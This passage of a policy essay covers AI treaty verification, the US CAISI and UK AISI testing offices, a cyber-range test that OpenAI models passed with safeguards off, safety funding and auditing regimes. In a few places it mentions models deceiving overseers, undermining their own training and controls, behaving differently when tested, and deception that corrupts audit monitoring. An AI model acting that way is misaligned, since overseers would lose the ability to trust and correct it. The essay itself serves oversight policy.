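Nuclear treaties are the most encouraging precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. The treaty didn't stop North Korea, which withdrew and built a bomb, or India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

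In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise start with training runs too large to hide and lower the size threshold only as verification improves.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private industry can tolerate inspections. Its members have declared 97 former weapons factories, and inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. However, no state used its right to demand a surprise inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because such a demand amounts to a public accusation.

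The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection regime. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An agreement that relies mainly on whistleblowers could likewise miss serious violations for years. States later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

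Frontier AI is currently more like nuclear technology than biology, because it needs scarce equipment and large, conspicuous sites. As training gets cheaper, AI becomes more like biology, where a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks just like legitimate research. This is a good reason to negotiate an agreement early.

### The case against a treaty

The simplest objection to an agreement is that the United States and China are rivals and won't trust each other. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from strict AI rules for fear of falling behind. They reply that a severe enough scare can make enemies cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did. The 1963 test ban followed within a year. Their reply is fair, but it implies that a serious treaty may have to wait for a near disaster, and that negotiators should have a draft treaty and working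 verification tools ready by then.

The possibility of secret projects is a more serious objection. Each government might suspect the other of hiding a data centre, and even a false suspicion could break the agreement. The most likely hiding place is a military or intelligence site, yet MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, because otherwise no great power would sign. Scher and colleagues rely on automated monitoring to make up for the reduced access, but much of that technology doesn't exist yet.

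American critics also worry about losing their country's lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cause this. A low limit on training would make America's larger stock of chips much less useful, so China would give up less than the United States. They reply that the lead is small, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A higher cap, or one that let both countries keep running their best existing models, would preserve more of the American advantage and might win more support in Washington.

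Verification could also give governments too much power. A register of chips, a list of approved research methods and files on thousands of scientists would be useful to a repressive state. MIRI argues that a race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument justifies the treaty only if superintelligence is close. Narrower rules would reduce the risk of abuse in any case. Baker and colleagues would confine verification to operations with thousands of chips, or possibly hundreds of thousands, and require several parties to approve any remote shutdown. Other countries might still object to MIRI's two-member council, which could bind them without giving them a vote.

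These objections are strong against a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP but much weaker against smaller steps. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest steps that would not require a company to stop anything: the two governments would begin with secure communications, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and the locations of their data centres, and tell each other about very large training runs before they start.

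A joint trial of verification would be a sensible addition. American and Chinese engineers could set up a small cluster in a third country, take turns hiding a forbidden training run on it, and see how often the other side found it. Neither government would have to reveal a real model. The trial would produce a measured detection rate, which is almost entirely missing from the debate.

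## Building a public evaluation body

Treaty inspectors, judges and officials with emergency powers all need a competent tester who doesn't work for the developer. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up a government office for this in 2023. Britain's AISI is now a large research organisation. America's CAISI is in the country with most of the leading developers, but has about a sixth of AISI's funding and has had three leaders in 2026.

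### What a testing office needs

Good staff are the hardest thing to get, because anyone who can find the limits of a frontier model can usually get a job at the company that built it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists new posts for AI research scientists at $143,913 and $169,279 a year in its fiscal 2027 budget request, and leading laboratories pay far more. A government office therefore has to offer other attractions, such as early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence decisions. CAISI has done this fairly well. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But staff who accepted lower pay for a chance to influence decisions have little reason to stay once they lose it.

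The office also needs its own computers. It can test a closed model on the developer's servers, but it has to run open-weight models itself, on a network that an agent can't escape. Tests of a model's weapons knowledge need classified facilities and staff with security clearances, because checking the answers may require secret information.

A public evaluation body needs access to a model early enough for the developer to fix any problems the body finds. It also needs legal authority to hold trade secrets, run weapons-related tests and share the results with other agencies. Government access can be uneven. The US federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic released it to selected organisations in April, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a bigger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

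### One evaluation from request to report

If a developer tells the office that it will release a model in six weeks, the two first agree on what the office will test, which version it will get and who may see the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. A model with its full safeguards might refuse the testers' requests, and they would not learn what it could do for someone who got round those safeguards.

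Engineers spend the second week connecting the model to tools and trying different instructions to get the best performance they can from it. Testers call this elicitation, and rushing it can make a dangerous model look harmless. The engineers then run each task many times, with an older model for comparison.

Next, evaluators have to read the transcripts to check whether the model found a solution by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. This can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, according to IFP. Another team attacks the release version with its safeguards on. AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

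In the fifth week the developer gets a draft, corrects any factual errors in it and starts fixing the weaknesses. Agencies that may have to act get a classified version, and the public gets a summary once the fixes are in place. The office should also test the fixes, a step that is easy to skip when the launch is days away.

### What Zero Energy showed

AISI's most striking recent result comes from a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts a whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months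 building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). They gave it strong security controls and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find its own.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median run cost $168.

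After 12 successes in a row, AISI can be fairly confident that the model's true success rate is at least 78% under the same conditions. A model with a success rate of p has a p¹² chance of such a run, which falls below 5% when p is less than 78%. Failures are harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, a model that failed 12 times in a row might still succeed on 22% of attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying at $168 per attempt.

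The test conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model can do in an unwatched network, but is weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version. Real defenders might notice an intruder within five hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the lack of defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts as general limits of its ranges. The setup error would be the easiest problem to fix, since another 12 runs at the median cost would total about $2,000 in computing.

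AISI can't order a company to do anything, but its findings reach people who can act on them. The day after the results came out, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### CAISI and AISI compared

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISI's $10 million as about an eighth of AISI's budget. These comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

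| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | About $15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, including models without safeguards |
| Publication | Stopped in June | Continuing, with some technical reports |
| Regulatory power | None | None |
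| Influence in 2026 | Small | Works closely with the NCSC; found flaws that developers acknowledged |

The two offices have much the same legal power, so CAISI's weakness must have other causes. One is money, and another is AISI's better connections. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but it can't say so if it isn't allowed to publish.

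### CAISI's 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

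On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

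CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Lutnick's June order. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, later cited CAISI when Congress asked who had evaluated the risks. But Transformer reports that these evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders. Both accounts could be true if officials used CAISI's work to support a decision they had reached for other reasons.

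In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

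### What a full programme would cost

IFP has published the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks CAISI received from the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and from Lutnick, estimated the staff for each, and compared the totals with those of AISI and other evaluators. IFP estimated that doing everything would cost up to $84 million a year. With a minimal budget of $26 million, CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but its staff would have little time for industry or foreign partners.

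IFP uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. Each person then costs about $350,000. IFP adds 10% to the staff bill for other overheads, then adds 10% of that sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The total is therefore about 1.3 times the staff bill (1.1 × 1.18). At that ratio, $84 million covers a staff bill of nearly $65 million, enough for about 185 people.

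| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff (implied) | About $12.7 million |
| Other overheads (implied) | About $6.5 million |
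| Contracts and grants (implied) | About $7.1 million |
| Computing (implied) | About $5.7 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

NIST has requested $16 million to add 34 posts, or about $470,000 each, while IFP's budget comes to about $454,000 per person. By this rough comparison, the overall scale of IFP's budget is plausible, although NIST would spend a much smaller share on salaries.

IFP's weakest assumption is that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. IFP uses it to argue that much of the engineering comes at the start and that staff can then move to other work. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and the new models beat it at the first attempt. If good cyber tests last only months, the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards won't fall much after the first wave, and may be too low.

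The salary assumption is also weak, but it affects the total less than one might expect. IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too low for senior researchers and too high for administrators. Raising 30 senior people to $300,000 would add about $7 million a year including markups, and federal pay limits are a bigger obstacle than that cost.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its evaluation office got the same share of government spending as the UK's. That looks too high. The federal government spends around $7 trillion a year, roughly four times as much as the British government, so the equivalent of AISI's budget would be nearer $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. In any case, a test costs much the same in a large country as in a small one, so $84 million is a better guide to what CAISI needs than either figure.

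### The money for 2027

The president's fiscal 2027 request would give CAISI $27 million, an $11 million base plus the $16 million increase. This is close to the budget for IFP's minimal programme. The administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview showed how quickly cyber capabilities were advancing. NIST promised eight published evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, but CAISI can't meet that target while the ban on publication lasts.

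Congress hasn't settled the budget. The House Appropriations Committee sent its bill to the full House in May. The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats, compared with about $844 million in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) was still awaiting a committee vote on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. IFP suggests that NIST could move some of its research money to CAISI, but this would be harder if the research budget shrank.

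A separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

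The bill has some useful provisions. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. But the office would expire after five years, and developers would still take part voluntarily.

When a developer gives CAISI information, the bill also forbids any government to use it to regulate the developer's related activity. This would encourage companies to share information. But if a developer's own data led CAISI to discover a dangerous capability, the developer could argue that the Commerce Secretary may not use the finding to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passes both bills, it should add an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.

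### Where to put it

A standards agency is a natural place to put people who write tests. NIST has a long record of working with companies, and it doesn't regulate them, so they have less reason to withhold information. Foreign customers can also trust its findings more easily than a spy agency's. But NIST sits low in a department whose main job is promoting business, and its director has little power to make the White House listen.

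A security agency has the opposite strengths. The NSA has classified facilities, experienced hackers and intelligence about real attacks, which is presumably why Trump's June order gave it a leading role in classified cyber testing. But the NSA is a poor choice for the whole job, because it normally works in secret and its cyber skills don't help much with biology or loss of control. The Energy Department may be a better compromise, since its laboratories already do both open science and classified nuclear work, and they have large computers. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there, or to the War or State departments.

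Moving CAISI towards the White House could give it more attention and perhaps more money, as some people told the Associated Press. It could also prevent a director from reporting that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a disfavoured company's model is safe. The second case also matters because of the administration's fight with Anthropic.

A separate agency within the Commerce Department looks like the best of these options. It would have its own budget and hiring rules, and could borrow classified facilities from the NSA and the Energy Department. The draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST in roughly this way. But reorganisation takes time and can drive away staff, so Congress should fund the present office while it decides.

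Wherever the testers work, someone else should make the final decision to block a model. An office that had publicly ordered a recall would find it hard to admit later that its test was wrong.

### Who can insist on access?

Voluntary access has worked better than sceptics might expect. Developers have given both offices unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and their engineers can help get the tests working, whereas a company obeying a legal order may hand over the minimum. But an office that relies on goodwill has a reason to soften its findings if a harsh report might end the next developer's cooperation.

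The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can fine developers that refuse.

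These powers solve the problem of uncooperative companies only if the AI Office has staff who can use them. An official who gets access to a model but doesn't know how to elicit its abilities will probably conclude that it is safe. The AI Office also belongs to an institution that wants a successful European AI industry, so it has conflicting aims.

The best arrangement is probably to give the testing office a legal right of access that it rarely has to use. The office and the developer could still agree on dates, technical help and confidentiality, but a developer that refused access would face consequences. The statute should require access to a version of the model without safeguards and set a minimum testing period, since two days with a model that refuses every dangerous request would be nearly worthless.

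### Secret or published results

An office has to keep its test questions and some attack methods secret, because a published attack may work on real systems before anyone can fix them. But it can leave out the details of an attack and still report how it tested a model, how often the model succeeded and what the test didn't cover, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes. AISI disclosed Zero Energy's setup error, so readers can take it into account. If CAISI made a similar error in June, the officials who read its report might never have found out.

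Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a more practical case for publication in a June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. The AI Security and Innovation Act wouldn't by itself restore such reports, because it allows the director to publish them but doesn't require it. Congress could instead require a public summary within, say, 60 days of each evaluation, with a written reason for any delay. The developer should be able to object to the release of trade secrets, but not to the release of its score.

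### Signs that the office is failing

Capture is the slowest failure and the hardest to see. The office might stop running tests that embarrass developers, let developers choose which version of a model it tests, or fill its senior posts with people who expect to work for them later. Politicians can capture it too. Outsiders can look for tests that the office planned but never reported, and for conclusions that get milder between a report's draft and its final version. An inspector general with access to both could compare them.

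Loss of staff is easier to measure. CAISI's leadership passed from Burns to Fall to Raman between April and July, and the Associated Press reports other departures. A useful warning sign would be a fall in the number of people who can run a biological or cyber evaluation without outside help. If only one or two remain, the office may keep announcing agreements it can no longer carry out.

An excellent office can still fail if no one has to respond to its findings. Like CAISI, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no power to regulate, but the Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Congress could give the Commerce Secretary a similar duty to answer CAISI's findings, with a deadline of a few days when a release is close. Under that rule, Secretary Lutnick would have had to say in June whether he agreed with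 CAISI's findings.

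## Paying for independent safety science and auditing

Even a well-funded CAISI couldn't audit every frontier developer and also invent better auditing methods. Non-profits, universities and small companies do much of the remaining work. Their money comes mostly from governments, a few philanthropists and the developers themselves. The developers also decide how much of a model outsiders may see.

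### A small field

METR, a non-profit in California, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. University groups do much of the basic research.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those in government offices. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the time, and Apollo about 15 to 20. If each person costs $350,000 a year, as IFP assumed for CAISI, 200 to 500 people would cost $70 million to $175 million a year. This estimate is crude but useful for checking totals that come from adding up grants.

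### Where the money comes from

The main public programmes are small by the standards of the industry.

| Funder | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK government and partners | Alignment Project, run by AISI | £27 million by February 2026 |
| ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research | Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years |
| US National Science Foundation and philanthropic partners | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, from 2023 |
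| Canadian government | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 |

The four come to roughly $50 million a year, assuming the British money lasts two years for the Alignment Project and four for ARIA's programme, and the American money lasts three. That total counts some money twice, because ARIA and the Canadian institute are both partners in the Alignment Project. It also includes £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the project, which isn't public money. The American figure is three years old and may not reflect current spending.

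The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Estimates for 2024 put all outside funding for AI safety at somewhat over $100 million, about half of it from Coefficient. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. People make them by adding up published grants, which misses anonymous donors and may count a three-year grant entirely in its first year. They also have to decide whether work such as making image classifiers more reliable counts as AI safety.

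Developers give outside researchers fairly little cash. OpenAI announced $10 million of grants in 2023, and a group of large developers set up a fund of similar size that year. Free use of models and access to unreleased ones are probably worth more to researchers, but a company can withdraw both at any time.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, not including salaries. Outside safety funding that year was therefore around 2% of one company's research computing. Epoch's figure is also uncertain, because it was pieced together from press reports and the company's statements. But if outside safety funding were twice as high and OpenAI's computing spending half as high, the share would still be under 10%.

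Nobody outside the developers knows how much they spend on their own safety work. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### The call for a third

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other experts published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

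No major developer or government is known to have adopted the target. The closest commitment was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing would have been about $1.7 billion, more than ten times what the whole outside field received. Outside organisations with a few hundred staff couldn't have spent that sensibly, so nearly all of it would have stayed inside the company. A company could also meet the target by relabelling work it already does. A much smaller share paid to outsiders would be easier to check and might do more good.

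### Grants, levies, fees, prizes and computing power

Grants suit basic research because nobody has to define the result in advance. The drawback is that researchers learn what their funders like. AI safety funders also have ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient's main donors, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. So did Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, who fund safety research through their own organisations. These ties are a good reason to want more public money in the field, though they don't mean that grantees go easy on Anthropic.

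A levy on developers would raise far more than philanthropy does. Each developer that the FRONTIER Act classes as "very large" would be spending an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. A 1% levy on that spending would raise at least $33 million a year from each developer, or about $167 million from five of them. Developers would have no say in who received the money as long as they didn't control the board that distributed it. A US levy would need an act of Congress, and a later Congress could divert the money.

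If companies pay for their own required audits, funding grows with the number of companies that need auditing, and taxpayers pay nothing. But auditors who depend on these fees have an incentive to please the companies they audit, and the fees don't cover research that no client wants.

Prizes work when judges can easily recognise success. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA paid $4 million to the team whose AI system was best at finding and fixing software flaws. It would be much harder to write the rules for a prize for proving that a model isn't deceiving its developer. Most entrants would also go unpaid.

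Public computing power helps university researchers who couldn't otherwise run large open-weight models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 advanced chips. If each performed like the chips in the earlier examples, the machine could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a sixth of the American frontier threshold, though many projects have to share the machine. That is plenty for studying existing models, but it doesn't give researchers access to the weights of closed ones.

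### What happens when the client pays

Credit ratings offer an unusually clean test of whether ratings depend on who pays for them. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

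A bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another credit rating agency. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work such as consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

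Making companies change audit firms has a poor record. Italy has required it since 1975, but that didn't prevent the fraud at the food company Parmalat. Grant Thornton had to give up Parmalat's main audit in 1999 but kept auditing a Cayman Islands subsidiary, which later claimed to have nearly €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. Changing auditors would also be hard in AI, where a developer might run out of qualified ones after two or three changes.

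Liability can lead auditors to refuse work. In 2010 Congress made rating agencies liable as experts when an issuer included their rating in its official documents. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings, sales of new asset-backed bonds stalled, and within days the regulator waived its rule that those documents must include one. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditors, who have far less money than developers, might likewise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems.

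The best evidence is for assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

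The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most. It also relied on a second inspector being able to measure the same chimney. Rechecking would catch less with AI, because no instrument can settle a disagreement between two evaluators about whether a model is deceptive. Assigning evaluators would still remove the simplest reason for leniency. Politics may be the greater obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign raters for some securities, but the final law ordered only a study.

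### Four levels of assurance

Most AI assessments so far have been short tests of one model, done under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, based on secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much to trust an audit's result.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What it would miss |
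|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, some documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between paperwork and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, continuous monitoring, any system or employee | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring |
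| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. At the start of 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. AAL-4 is meant to be good enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

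The case for auditing the whole company is that an accurate finding about one part can still give a misleading picture of the overall danger. For example, a public chatbot might refuse every dangerous request while staff use a more capable version with no safeguards. A thief who copies the model's weights can also bypass even an excellent filter on the public product. Auditors should also state which version and settings their conclusion covers, and the conclusion should lapse when either changes.

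Finding enough qualified people would be a bigger obstacle to AAL-2 than money. Two audits a year at ten developers would cost about $20 million at the lowest estimate, much less than the levy above would raise. To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting big accounting firms work with specialists in AI or biology.

### Private auditors under public oversight

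Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do the audits because they can pay more and adapt faster than a government can. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and to the security testers they hire to break into their networks. But without oversight, private auditors may compete to be lenient, so a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would set standards, repeat some audits and withdraw the accreditation of bad auditors. The government would approve its standards. To prevent capture, people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats, and several governments could appoint members.

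The division of labour makes sense, although many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could win business from it, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. The overseer would also need protection from the firms it inspects. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million fine, in part because former PCAOB employees at the firm had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any single client. Financial auditors often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly meet it.

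Brundage and colleagues warn that client-paid audits can turn into rubber-stamping, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the client to pay. For the lower levels they list alternatives, such as a levy, a pool run by a regulator, or payment by insurers or business customers, but don't choose one. Insurers would want an accurate estimate of the risk, but only of the losses they cover. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on payment by the end of 2026. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act still leave developers to hire their own auditors.

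### Licensed verifiers

The U.S. House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have CAISI's director license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would get a developer to correct a problem. The director could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate for every category of catastrophic risk.

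Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would hire an IVO within a year and have a new audit every six months. The IVO could ask for unredacted records and interview staff. A developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access. The lead auditor would sign the report personally and send it to the director. If new evidence invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so.

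The draft's rules on access are strong, but it lets the developer choose its auditor and leaves the details of conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would have trouble telling a lenient auditor from a strict one. An IVO would have little reason to fear lawsuits from victims, because the draft gives it much the same immunity as the FRONTIER Act gives its assessors.

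That leaves the threat of losing the licence, but the draft's rules for revoking it are flawed. The director must revoke a licence after certain findings, including that a model the IVO verified has failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. An auditor that discovers its own mistake must report it within a week and could lose its business for doing so. The director should have to revoke a licence for negligence or concealment, but be free to let an auditor keep its licence if it promptly reports its own error. CAISI would also need more staff to oversee the IVOs.

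### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have recently started letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), saying that testing the finished model comes too late. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and some risks depend on how staff use and monitor the model.

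In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic.

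OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' training and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the assessor's own terms.

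| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment from the developer | None | None, though OpenAI supplies computing power and equipment |
| Publication | No veto | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
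| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the promise. The ban on discussing internal models seems the most serious restriction, since those models are often the most capable. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

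### What readers don't get to see

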